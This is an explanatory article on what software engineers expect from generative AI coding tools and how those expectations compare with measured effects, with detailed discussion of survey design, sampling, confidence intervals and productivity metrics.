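# What software engineers expect from generative AI, and how it compares with measured effects on productivity, code quality and process efficiency

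## What is an expectation about AI coding tools, and what is it compared with?

Generative AI tools for software development produce code, tests, explanations or documents when an engineer asks for them. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text and code to continue a given text plausibly. Since about 2022 these tools have gone from a novelty to standard equipment. Companies, researchers and tool makers regularly ask engineers how much time the tools will save, whether the code will get better and whether finished work will reach customers sooner. An engineer's answer is an expectation, a forecast of what a tool will do. Checking it requires evidence other than opinion, usually measured times or records from the systems where companies keep their code.

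### From request to release

Software work starts with a request, such as a customer's fault report or a product manager's request for a new feature, which somebody records as an issue, a short entry in the team's tracking system. An engineer works out what the issue requires, reads the existing code, changes it and tests the result. The engineer saves the work in small steps (commits) and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read before it joins the shared code. A reviewer comments, the engineer makes corrections, and one of them merges the change. Automated systems build the program and run its tests, and the team deploys it to customers. Somebody then has to monitor it and repair it when it breaks.

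Line completion helps at only one point in this sequence, when the engineer is typing code. The tool proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the engineer accepts or ignores them. Chat can help at more points, because an engineer can paste in an error message, ask what an unfamiliar file does or talk through a design before writing anything. A coding agent carries out several steps in a row. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent in the code editor Cursor as able to search and edit files, run commands, ask the user for details, and debug a program without constant input. With an agent, the engineer's own work shifts towards specifying the change and checking it.

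Developers use AI less in the later stages of software development. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew, while 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot running systems. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, and its yearly survey is among the most widely cited in the field.

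### From completion to agents

GitHub, a code-hosting service, opened its completion tool Copilot to all developers in June 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and engineers soon used it for code too. But GitHub's *The new identity of a developer* reports that developers interviewed in 2023 wanted to keep AI away from decisions and from code that implements entire tasks. They thought it unreliable for large pieces of work, and they saw writing code as a core part of their identity.

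According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), agents became established in late 2024 and early 2025. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 31% of respondents used them at work, and 14% did so daily. By late April 2026, the shares were 59% and 37% in a smaller poll of 1,100 people. Of these users, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own.

JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, found still higher use in its survey of more than 15,000 professional developers from May to July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. In January, JetBrains (2026) had found that the same share, 90%, regularly used an AI tool of any kind, including chatbots. About 39% of developers used Anthropic's agent Claude Code at work by the summer, up from 18% in January, while Copilot use had fallen from 29%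 to 21% within a year.

Stack Overflow has the longest series on the use of AI tools of every type. The share of its respondents who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The 2026 figure is 83%, according to *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), by the training firm Ardan Labs. The 2026 figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Stack Overflow changed its question. Until 2025 it asked about AI tools "in your development process", and in 2026 it asked about tools or agents "in your role at work", with a list of types to tick. Respondents are also volunteers, whom Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

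That may be part of why the two companies' figures for agents differ. Among the AI users in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 66% used coding agents, compared with JetBrains' 90%. JetBrains counted only people who program in a professional role, set quotas by region, and reweighted the answers to resemble its estimate of the world's developers. By either figure, an engineer surveyed in 2026 probably had an agent at hand, while one surveyed a year or two earlier probably did not, so their answers to the same question can be about quite different tools.

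### Productivity, code quality and process efficiency

Productivity is valuable work per unit of working time. A team that used to finish four useful features a month, and now finishes five in the same hours, has become more productive. Value is hard to observe, so researchers use stand-ins such as the time a task takes, the number of commits or pull requests, or engineers' ratings of themselves. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five of them. Studies that report different effects on "productivity" may therefore have measured different things.

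Code quality is how correct, secure and easy to change the code is. For example, a good function for calculating refunds rounds correctly, has no flaws an attacker could exploit, and lets a newcomer change the refund rules in an afternoon without breaking the invoices.

Process efficiency is how quickly and smoothly work passes from request to running software. If customers ask for an export button on 1 March and can use it on 20 March, the process took 19 days, even if writing the code took only a few hours. In *EngThrive*, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft call this span "idea-to-customer" time and use it as their main measure of speed. They reject pull request time as a substitute because it leaves out everything before the first commit and after the merge.

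A gain in productivity, code quality or process efficiency can leave the other two unchanged or make them worse. An engineer who writes changes twice as fast may only lengthen the queue for review, so that customers wait as long as before. Code that passes its tests today may be so tangled that the next change takes a week. Faster coding also saves only a limited share of the working day. Houck and colleagues discuss the finding that AI assistants cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56%, from which managers tend to conclude that their company should ship 50% more. But writing new code fills only about 15% of an average developer's day, or 25–30% with testing and debugging included. Saving 56% of the time spent writing new code would therefore free about 8% of the day. If the same saving held for all the testing and debugging, which nobody has shown, it would free up to about 17%.

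The best-known attempt to separate such things is the SPACE framework, which Forsgren, Storey and colleagues published in 2021 in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*. Its name comes from the initials of its five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How fulfilled and healthy developers are | Survey answers on burnout |
| Performance | The outcome of the work | Absence of bugs, use of a feature by customers |
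| Activity | Counts of actions and outputs | Commits, pull requests, completed reviews |
| Communication and collaboration | How people work together | Quality of reviews, time for a newcomer to settle in |
| Efficiency and flow | Progress without interruption or delay | Number of handoffs, waiting time |

Code quality falls mostly under the performance dimension, and process efficiency falls mostly under efficiency and flow. Productivity draws on all five dimensions. Forsgren and colleagues advise teams to measure at least three dimensions and to include at least one measure of perception, such as a survey. They also warn that a team that maximises speed may ship more bugs.

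Activity is the easiest dimension both to count and to misread. Counts can rise because a tool makes code wordier without making it do more, or because an engineer splits one pull request into three. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), which applies SPACE to generative AI, adds that high activity without better performance may mean that effort has shifted, for instance from writing code to reviewing it, rather than shrunk. High activity can also coincide with burnout. Houck and colleagues report that in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, before the AI tools, pull requests per developer at Microsoft rose by more than 20%, while 78% of developers said that they felt burned out.

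### Forecast, belief and measurement

Suppose an engineer, Marta, has to add an export button to an invoicing page. Before she starts, she guesses that the job would take her 120 minutes without AI and will take 90 with it. Her expectation is a time saving of 25%. She does the job with an AI agent and afterwards estimates that it saved her about a fifth of the time. This is a perceived effect, a user's own estimate of what a tool has done.

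A clock on Marta's desk shows that she spent 110 minutes on the button. That time alone doesn't give a measured effect, because nobody knows how long the same job would have taken her without the agent. The 120 minutes were a guess, and she can't repeat the job as if she had never done it. Measuring the effect requires many such jobs, with Marta and her colleagues doing some with AI and some without, and a comparison of the recorded times. If the jobs with AI average 110 minutes and comparable jobs without it average 100, the measured effect is 10% more time. Marta would then have been wrong both when she forecast that AI would save time and when she later believed that it had.

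In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced developers forecast that the AI tools of early 2025 would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but their recorded times were 19% longer with AI.

Many surveys cited as evidence of what engineers expect actually record the effects they perceive. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, asked developers in 2025 how AI had affected their work over the last three months, not what they expected to happen next. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and ran the trial by Becker and colleagues, used the same wording to ask about the previous year, the present and the year ahead, so its respondents' beliefs and forecasts can be compared. It asked separately about the speed of work and its value, which can change by different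 amounts. Perceived effects also need to be distinguished from measured ones, because in the review by Wittig and colleagues, favourable results were more common where researchers had collected perceptions than where they had used objective measures.

### Trials, records and margins of error

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people may use the tool, or on which tasks. With enough random assignments, the two groups are roughly alike in everything else, such as the difficulty of the work or the skill of the engineers, so any remaining difference in time probably comes from the tool. Becker and colleagues had their developers list real issues and forecast the time for each before a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. This prevented anyone from picking the easy issues for AI or splitting up the work afterwards to inflate the count. Such trials are expensive, and METR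 thinks they may become more so, since the extra effort of working without AI keeps growing.

Observational records come from ordinary work and include logs of commits and reviews, release dates, and data on who used which tool. They cost less than a trial and cover far more engineers and a far wider range of tasks. However, engineers are not randomly assigned to use the tools. If the most productive engineers are also the first to take up agents, their higher output will appear to be caused by the agents even if the agents had no effect. Statistical adjustment removes this selection effect only to the extent that researchers know what to adjust for.

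Every study uses a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. Researchers therefore report a confidence interval around their estimate, usually a 95% interval. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose Marta's team reports 10% more time with AI, with an interval from 8% less to 28% more. Those data are compatible with a small saving or a serious loss, so the team has not shown that the tool slows anyone down.

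### Percentages and multipliers

Some researchers report a change in time and others a multiple of speed. The time change is the time with AI divided by the time without AI, minus one, so that a negative number means a saving. The speed multiplier is the same fraction turned over, the time without AI divided by the time with AI. Hence:

speed multiplier = 1 / (1 + time change)

| A one-hour task with AI takes | Time change | Calculation | Speed multiplier |
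|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% less | 1 / 0.50 | 2x |
| 48 minutes | 20% less | 1 / 0.80 | 1.25x |
| 72 minutes | 20% more | 1 / 1.20 | 0.83x |

The phrase "20% faster" can mean either 20% less time or 20% more speed. If it means 20% less time, an hour's task takes 48 minutes and the engineer works at 1.25 times the old speed. If it means 20% more speed, the task takes 50 minutes, a saving of just under 17%. The difference is greater for larger percentages. The "56% faster" that Houck and colleagues discuss would be about 2.3 times the old speed if it is a cut in time, but 1.56 times if it is a gain in speed. Becker and colleagues acknowledge "a mild abuse of language" in using "speedup" and "slowdown", which properly describe rates, for percentage changes in time.

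The formula converts a single ratio, not an average of several. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI. With AI, one takes half an hour (2x) and the other takes two hours (0.5x). The multipliers average 1.25x, which looks like a gain, but the engineer has spent two and a half hours on work that would have taken two without AI. Dividing the total time without AI by the total time with AI gives the correct multiplier, 0.8x.

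## How do questionnaires ask engineers about AI's effects?

Most figures for what engineers expect of AI, or believe it has done for them, come from online questionnaires that take about 15 minutes. The results depend on who answers, how the researchers word each question and which answers they offer. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) describe their questionnaire in detail, from the first draft to the final percentages, in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Between May and November 2025, they collected usable answers from 204 software practitioners in 38 countries.

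### From research question to percentages

Giray and colleagues wanted to know how widely engineers used generative AI, what benefits and difficulties they encountered, what support their organisations gave, and how they expected AI to affect their profession. They broke these four research questions into items that a person could answer quickly. For instance, the question about benefits became separate items on time, quality and whether the respondent used any objective metric.

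Before sending out a questionnaire, researchers usually run a pilot, in which a few people fill in the draft and point out what confused them. Five experienced software professionals piloted Giray and colleagues' questionnaire, and a social scientist who specialises in surveys checked the revised version. A pilot can catch questions that people misread, but it can't show whether their answers are true, because the people in the pilot are no better than anyone else at judging how much time AI saves them.

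Nobody has a list of the world's software engineers to sample at random, so Giray and colleagues combined three methods to find respondents. Convenience sampling means taking the people who are easiest to reach, here the researchers' professional contacts on email and LinkedIn. Purposive sampling means picking people deliberately, usually for variety. The researchers looked for contacts in different countries, sent the questionnaire to at most two people in any one organisation, and stopped promoting it in Brazil and Türkiye once each had supplied about 20 responses. In snowball sampling, the people already chosen lead the researchers to others they know.

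The resulting group was varied but uneven. All 21 respondents from Latin America came from Brazil, and all nine from South Asia came from India. The most common role was project or team manager (59 people), ahead of full-stack developer (49), although respondents could choose more than one role. Some answers about time saved on engineering work may therefore come from people who do little of it.

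Researchers then remove unusable responses. Giray and colleagues received 223 responses and dropped ten from people who had declined to take part and nine from people who claimed to use AI but named no valid software activity. For closed questions, researchers mostly count the answers. Free-text answers take more work. One researcher split each answer into separate points and labelled them, for example as "cycle time reduction", and the rest of the team discussed and checked the labels.

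### Four ways to put the question

The most common format is the Likert item, a statement or question that people answer on a short ordered scale, such as five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers also ask engineers to choose a range of time, give a percentage, or answer in their own words. Each format can capture information that the others miss.

| Format | Example | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
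|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement item | "GenAI tools enable me to achieve better quality of my work" (Giray and colleagues) | Which way opinion leans, and how many people share it | How large the effect is |
| Time bands | Hours now needed for a job that used to take eight (Giray and colleagues) | A rough size, in a familiar unit | Any effect smaller than the step between two options |
| Percentage estimate | Share of a team's work that AI supports (DORA) | Finer differences between respondents | Whether a respondent has any basis for the number |
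| Open text | Benefits of using AI for a named activity (Giray and colleagues) | What comes to mind unprompted, including things the researchers had not thought of | How many others would agree if asked directly |

The format of a question can by itself change the apparent result. When Giray and colleagues asked AI users to describe the benefits in their own words, about 35% mentioned better quality. When they showed nearly the same group a statement that AI improves quality, 82% agreed. An engineer who writes "saves time" in an empty box may also think the code has improved but not bother to add it. Ticking "somewhat agree" takes little effort, and the statement suggests the answer. The open question probably understates how many people see a gain in quality, and the agree-or-disagree question may well overstate it.

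Bands have a different weakness, which is that the same gain can rank high in one survey and low in another. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Innovation in Software Engineering*, Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros (2026) asked how AI had affected development speed and productivity. Their bands for a gain were 5–15%, 15–30% and more than 30%. An engineer who now does eight hours' work in six saves 25% of the time and works 33% faster. She would fall in the highest band of this survey but on the lowest step for a gain in the survey by Giray and colleagues.

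An estimate of hours saved per week is hard to interpret without knowing which hours it is being compared with. Four hours is 10% of a 40-hour week, but it is two-thirds of the time spent writing new code if that takes up 15% of the week, or six hours. Percentages have the same problem unless the researchers state the base, and they also share the ambiguity of "20% faster". Surveys can reduce the confusion by defining the quantity first, as METR did for speed and value.

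### The eight-hour job

To measure productivity, Giray and colleagues asked AI users roughly how long they now spend on an activity that took eight hours without the tools. The 162 users answered as follows. The last two columns show the results of the formula for speed multipliers.

| Time now needed | Share of users | Time change | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 26.6% | 75% less | 4x |
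| 4 hours | 43.1% | 50% less | 2x |
| 6 hours | 25.7% | 25% less | 1.33x |
| 8 hours (no gain) | 3.5% | none | 1x |
| Longer than before | 1.2% | more | below 1x |

If "longer than before" counts as ten hours, the average is about 4.2 hours. On average, users believed that AI had cut the time nearly in half, a speedup of about 1.9 times. About 95% reported some gain.

These are perceived effects, and they depend on engineers' memory of how long such work took before. The options are also so coarse that an engineer who thinks she saves 10% has to choose between no gain and a saving of 25%. More importantly, the respondents had just named the activities for which they use AI, so they probably had those in mind, and people tend to use a tool where they think it helps. The answers therefore don't mean that AI halved anyone's working week.

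On quality, respondents rated how much they agreed that the tools enable them to do better work in the activity they had named. About 47% strongly agreed, 35% somewhat agreed, 9% were neutral and another 9% disagreed. Disagreement is ambiguous, because someone whose work stayed the same and someone whose work got worse could both tick "strongly disagree". Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant. In the free-text answers, Giray and colleagues found that people used the word for code with fewer defects, for clearer documentation, and for tests that covered cases they had overlooked.

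A third question was whether respondents used an objective metric for size, productivity and quality. Of the 115 answers, 58% were simply "no". The most common metrics among the rest were story points (19%) and velocity (12%). Story points are a team's own estimate of the effort a piece of work will take, and velocity is the number of points the team completes in a set period, often two weeks. Both therefore depend on the judgement of the people doing the work, even though respondents gave them as objective metrics. Only about 2% named code coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run.

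Nearly all the respondents believe that generative AI saves them time, and most believe that quality has improved, but most have no records to check either belief. Giray and colleagues warn of optimism bias and of social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes a good impression. For example, an engineer whose employer has just bought the tools may be reluctant to report no benefit from them.

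Most of the questionnaire's forecasting questions are in a later block about jobs, skills and pay over the next five years. That block has no question about how much faster respondents expect to become.

### Very narrow intervals

Giray and colleagues estimate that 43.05% of users now need four hours, with a confidence interval from 42.83% to 43.28%. That interval looks very narrow for 162 answers.

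The interval comes from bootstrapping, a way of estimating uncertainty by reusing the sample. A computer draws 162 answers at random from the original 162, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It does this 1,000 times, each time calculating the share who need four hours. The spread of the results shows how much the figure depends on who happened to be in the sample.

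That spread should be much wider than the published interval. For a share of 43% among 162 people, the standard formula for a 95% margin gives:

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 162) ≈ 0.076

This is a margin of about 7.6 percentage points either way, compared with 0.2 points in the paper. Dividing 7.6 by the square root of 1,000 gives 0.24, so the published interval seems to show how precisely the average of the 1,000 resamples is estimated. Using 10,000 resamples would make the interval even narrower, even with no new respondents.

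Even the wider margin would apply to the profession only if the 162 people were a random sample of it. Resampling reuses the existing responses, so it can't account for engineers whom none of the researchers' contacts knew. Giray and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals describe variation within the sample and do not by themselves support claims about a wider population.

This matters most for comparisons between small groups. Among practitioners with ten or more years of experience, 31% said they now needed only two hours, compared with 22% of those with up to four years. The less experienced group had only 35 people, so 22% is about eight of them, and a few different answers would close the gap. The difference is therefore weak evidence that AI helped the most experienced practitioners most.

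### Expectations as wishes

Well before ChatGPT, software researchers were surveying engineers about their "expectations", meaning what engineers required of a tool rather than what they predicted it would do. The researchers then checked whether academic research was working on those requirements.

Franch, Méndez Fernández and Zimmermann (2017), in *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research*, describe an early related study, published in 2015, in which Lo, Nagappan and Zimmermann asked Microsoft practitioners to rate research ideas from 571 papers. Lo and his colleagues gathered 17,913 ratings from 512 people and asked, among other things, why practitioners considered some of the ideas unwise. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, surveyed 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries on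 what would make them willing to adopt a fault localisation tool, which helps programmers find the code that causes a failure. They compared the answers with papers from 2011 to 2015. Wan, Xia and colleagues, in *Perceptions, Expectations, and Challenges in Defect Prediction*, likewise compared practitioners' views with research findings on tools that predict where bugs will occur.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion*, cite the fault localisation study as a model for their method but add interviews at the start. They talked to 15 professionals from seven companies for 45 to 60 minutes each, asking them to describe a good completion tool in their own words. Two researchers wrote the opinions on cards and separately sorted them into draft survey statements. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (a measure of agreement beyond chance,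 on which 1 is perfect), and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The interviews kept the survey from being limited to the researchers' own ideas.

Wang and colleagues illustrated each use of code completion in their survey with a screenshot or short animation and added an "I don't understand" option to every question. They asked contacts at Microsoft, Intel, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies to complete the survey and pass it on. They received 611 responses and discarded 12 that had taken less than two minutes, leaving 599. Finally, they read the research on code completion published in leading venues from 2012 to 2022 and noted what each of the 26 relevant papers had tried to do.

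The comparison showed clear mismatches between what respondents wanted and what researchers had published. For example, 86% of respondents wanted path completion, which fills in the location of a file or folder, but no paper addressed it. Most papers on completing whole lines focused on predicting the next line, which only 43% wanted. None covered predicting the skeleton of a class or method, the most popular request in that category. About 85% of respondents would be satisfied if suggestions for a single word or symbol arrived within 200 milliseconds, but two of the published methods took several seconds.

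A survey like this is good at finding neglected problems, but it can't show whether a tool delivers what engineers want from it. When 86% "expect" path completion, they are saying what they want, which no measurement of speed could prove wrong. Some respondents had never used a tool that completes whole lines, so they were setting requirements for something they knew mainly from an animation. Only about 13% had used Copilot or Microsoft's similar tool IntelliCode.

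### Expected usefulness as a cause of adoption

Researchers who study why people adopt new technology use expectations in a third way. Their central concept is performance expectancy, the degree to which a person believes that using a system will help them do their job better. The term comes from the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003. The concept builds on Fred Davis's "perceived usefulness" from 1989. Researchers usually measure performance expectancy by asking respondents how much they agree with statements, for example that the system lets them finish tasks more quickly.

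In the theory, performance expectancy is one of three beliefs that shape a person's intention to use a system. The other two are about how easy the system will be to use and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. When Venkatesh and colleagues tested the theory in workplaces, performance expectancy predicted intention better than anything else in the model.

Researchers treat engineers' expectations as a cause of adoption because an engineer can't observe what a coding agent does for her until she has spent some weeks learning to use it, and she will only do that if she thinks it will be worth the time. This is a practical concern for a company that has bought a thousand licences, because the software saves no time if engineers don't use it.

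Engineers' expectations can predict whether they adopt a tool even when those expectations are wrong. An engineer who expects to halve her working time but saves 5% may adopt the tool just as readily as one who forecast 5% from the start. A strong link between performance expectancy and use is therefore not evidence that the tool works. The link may also be overstated, because both are usually measured in the same questionnaire, and someone enthusiastic about AI may rate both generously.

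Usefulness may also matter less for these tools than the theory suggests. Giray and colleagues cite research by Daniel Russo in which adoption depended mainly on how well AI tools fit engineers' existing way of working. But to the extent that expectations do drive adoption, surveys of users over-represent engineers who expected a lot from the tools, because those who expected little don't adopt them and so aren't asked about productivity.

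### Faults that tilt the answers

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who write code for their research. The survey asked those who had never tried the tools, or had tried them and given up, an open question about why, and then ended for them. That question drew 210 written replies. Only the remaining scientists rated their productivity, so the ratings left out people who had dropped the tools because they found them useless.

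The same filter applies to the survey by Giray and colleagues, where about a fifth of respondents did not use AI and skipped the questions on its effects. The 95% who reported saving time are therefore 95% of users, or about 76% of the whole sample. Most of the other 24% did not use AI, so the survey can't show how it would have affected their time.

One-sided wording has a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues used nine statements based on the SPACE framework, and all nine describe a gain, such as "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool". A scientist whom the tool slows down can only disagree, but one who has noticed no difference would naturally disagree too. The average score can therefore show how enthusiastic respondents are, but not whether the tool made their work worse.

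Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros used both one-sided and neutral wording in one questionnaire. They asked to what extent AI had "improved" the team's agility, meaning its ability to respond to changing requirements, and reported answers ranging from significant improvement to no change. They also asked whether AI tools "enhance or limit" creative problem-solving, and a small but notable group answered that the tools limit it. The questions cover different topics, so the wording may not explain the whole difference, but people are more likely to report a drawback when the question mentions one.

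Low or unknown response rates make it hard to tell whom the answers represent. Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros wrote to more than 1,000 addresses and received 64 complete responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. So at least 93% of the people they contacted are missing from the results, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI. O'Brien and colleagues can't calculate a response rate because, besides writing to 18,851 addresses at the University of Michigan, they advertised in newsletters and chat groups, and anyone could forward the link.

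Statistical checks on a questionnaire don't catch these faults. Fernández-y-Fernández and Aguilar Cisneros report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for seven of their questions. This statistic approaches 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together, and researchers treat a high value as a sign of reliability. The seven questions covered topics as different as how often respondents used AI, how it had affected their productivity, and how they expected it to transform the field within five years. The researchers conclude that people see AI adoption as a single whole, but respondents may equally have had a general opinion of AI and answered every question in line with it. O'Brien and colleagues also found answers on the five SPACE dimensions so closely related that they combined them into one score, and they doubt that the scale measures five separate things.

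### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a balanced scale. DORA's questionnaire for its report *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* offered seven steps for AI's effect on productivity, from "extremely increased" to "extremely decreased", with "no impact" in the middle and a separate option for people who don't know. This lets engineers report that AI has slowed them down, and by how much.

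In that questionnaire, DORA also asked respondents to forecast AI's impact on product quality and the speed and stability of software delivery, among other things. It randomly assigned each respondent to answer for the next year, the next five years or the next ten. Because each person saw only one period, nobody could create an upward trend by raising their answer for each longer period. Differences between the groups are therefore more likely to reflect what engineers really think about the near and distant future.

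Reverse-coded items counter acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a statement claims. Researchers word some statements so that agreeing expresses a negative view of AI. For example, they might pair "AI saves me time" with "Checking AI's code takes me longer than writing it myself". Before the analysis, they flip the scores of the reversed items, so that a 4 on a five-point scale becomes a 2. Someone who ticks "agree" for every statement would average 4 on a one-sided questionnaire, which looks like support for AI. If half of the items are reversed, the average is a neutral 3.

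Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, reversed 14 of the 40 Likert items in their survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh. A person who agreed with every item would still average 3.3, so the reversals only partly correct for a tendency to agree. They also report results item by item, where reversed items can't offset that tendency. Reversed items do help identify people who tick the same box throughout, since agreeing with two opposing statements makes little sense. But a hurried reader may miss a "not" and give the opposite of the answer they meant.

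Rewording a questionnaire cannot correct respondents' honest mistakes or make up for people missing from the sample. Latif and colleagues, for example, recruited only active users of AI. They suspected that developers' accounts of how they check AI's work might be unreliable, so they also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual tools. Partway through each session, they asked the developer to explain, fix or change a specific part of the code.

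Latif and colleagues' survey asked respondents which of nine tasks they most often handed over to AI. In the sessions, the developers they observed also had work they preferred to do themselves, including setting up the project, choosing software packages, handling logins and designing the database. The survey's list included none of this work, and no pilot had caught the omission.

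## Which parts of their work do engineers expect AI to improve?

Engineers see the most benefit from AI in productivity, followed by the development process and then software quality. The clearest evidence for this ranking comes from *The Illusion of Relief*, a small survey from the University of Oulu in Finland. Between 28 October 2025 and 10 January 2026, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) asked 44 practitioners in nine organisations to rate all three outcomes.

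The respondents averaged 14.6 years of development experience, and 33 of them used AI daily. Developers were the largest group (19 people), and the others worked in testing, architecture, management and similar roles. The respondents rated AI's impact on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Moderately or very positive | Mean rating out of 7 | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 72.7% (32 people) | 6.1 | 2.3% (1 person) |
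| Process execution | 52.3% (23 people) | 5.7 | 4.5% (2 people) |
| Software quality | 40.9% (18 people) | 5.2 | 9.1% (4 people) |

Respondents were judging tools they already used, so these are perceived effects. If the middle step, 4, means no effect, even the average rating for quality is positive, so the group as a whole thought AI had helped quality, though less than speed.

One plausible reason for the order is that engineers notice saved time immediately, while a fault may appear months later and be handled by someone else. The responses fit this explanation, but the difference is small, with one person uncertain about productivity and only four about quality.

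With 44 respondents, the evidence is stronger for the top of the ranking than for the bottom. Fourteen more people gave a high rating to productivity than to quality, a gap that chance would not easily produce. Only five more gave a high rating to process than to quality. Even if those five were the only people who rated the two differently, all five would favor the same one by chance about one time in 16.

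The nine organisations passed the invitation on to their staff, so the response rate is unknown. Because colleagues tend to share tools and rules, 44 answers from nine workplaces also provide less information than answers from 44 different workplaces.

Other surveys had broadly similar results. In a survey by Giray and colleagues, more AI users reported saving time than reported better quality, although the two questions had different formats. On process, Atlassian, which sells project-tracking software, found that only 28% of developers noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

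### Hours saved and hours spent checking

In the Oulu survey, 24 of the 44 practitioners estimated that AI saved them at least four hours a week, and 38 said that it had improved their development process. Only 23 rated its effect on process execution as moderately or very positive, presumably because many people saw just a slight improvement.

The same respondents described a lot of extra work. Twenty-eight said that AI invents facts, 24 that it produces incorrect output, and 16 that they have to review more because it needs so many rounds of correction. Fifteen found prompting difficult and slow. Nearly all of them (41) said that output quality depends strongly on their input, so someone first has to give the tool context about the system and the business. One person described a cycle of reviewing, prompting again and re-evaluating that can take more effort than working without AI.

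It is unclear whether engineers subtracted the time spent checking AI output from the hours they reported saving. An engineer who avoids four hours of typing but spends three hours checking might have reported saving either four hours or one. Dasanayake and colleagues did not measure workload directly and leave open whether total mental effort rose or fell.

When asked about their future roles, respondents expected to spend more of their effort guiding AI, defining requirements, making architectural decisions, validating output and coordinating agents. One described this as "more defining & reviewing, less actual coding." They also expected to keep responsibility for the work. Thirty-nine wanted humans to control final decisions, and 32 held developers accountable for code that AI had written. If they are right, faster coding will leave engineers with more code to approve.

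### What people expect before they try it

Between 15 May and 4 June 2025, the Oulu group surveyed 64 people involved in testing or quality assurance for *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 34 had used AI for testing, 16 regularly and 18 as an experiment. The other 30 had not, although some may have used it for other work. Their answers about AI in testing are therefore expectations rather than reports of experience.

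| Benefit | Users who agreed (of 34) | Non-users who agreed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Less time or effort | 100% (34) | 86.7% (26) |
| A wider range of test cases | 100% (34) | 83.3% (25) |
| Help with debugging | 97.1% (33) | 70.0% (21) |

Non-users expected a lot from AI, but users were even more positive. The gap is four or five people for time and for the range of tests. It is wider for debugging, where nine non-users and only one user did not agree that AI would help.

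Some of those nine may have had no opinion rather than a low one. Non-users often chose "no opinion" on technical points. For example, 33% did so when asked whether AI-written tests are hard to maintain, compared with 6% of users. Engineers can fairly easily imagine a tool writing a list of tests, but it is harder for them to guess whether it could find the cause of a failure in their own system.

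The testers who use AI and those who don't are different people, and those who expected the most may have tried it first, so the comparison doesn't show that AI exceeds testers' expectations. Still, 29 of the 30 non-users were interested in using AI for testing. Researchers would have to question the same testers before and after they started using AI to find out whether experience raises or lowers expectations. The figures also include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

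In this sample, people who had tried AI thought better of its benefits than non-users did, but they were also more worried about errors. When asked to pick three main risks, 74% of users chose incorrect results, compared with 60% of non-users, and 62% chose irrelevant or inaccurate content, compared with 47%. Non-users were more concerned about a lack of transparency (43%, compared with 26% of users).

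Across both groups, 60 of the 64 respondents agreed that AI reduces time or effort, and 55 agreed that it improves the quality and consistency of testing. More respondents again agreed about time than about quality, but nearly everyone agreed with every item, so the responses barely distinguish between the two.

### Work to hand over and work to keep

Engineers' expectations of AI vary widely between tasks, which broad ratings don't show. The most detailed evidence on these differences comes from Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and employs tens of thousands of developers. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey emailed in July 2025 to 8,000 of its developers, chosen at random. About 15% responded, and 860 responses remained after the researchers removed incomplete and careless answers and those of 24 people with no experience of AI.

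Each developer chose two or three areas of work. For each task in those areas, they rated how open they were to AI support and how often they used it. They also rated how valuable and demanding the task was, how accountable they felt for the result, and how well the task fitted their interests and professional identity.

Developers already used AI heavily for coding and testing, and wanted it to get better at both. They also wanted help with setting up environments, monitoring systems, running release pipelines and writing documentation, but used AI much less for these tasks. They were least interested in AI help with mentoring, customer support, communication with stakeholders, project planning and system design. Choudhuri and colleagues compared each task with the average of all 20, so "low" interest means below average, and some developers may still have wanted plenty of help with those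 tasks.

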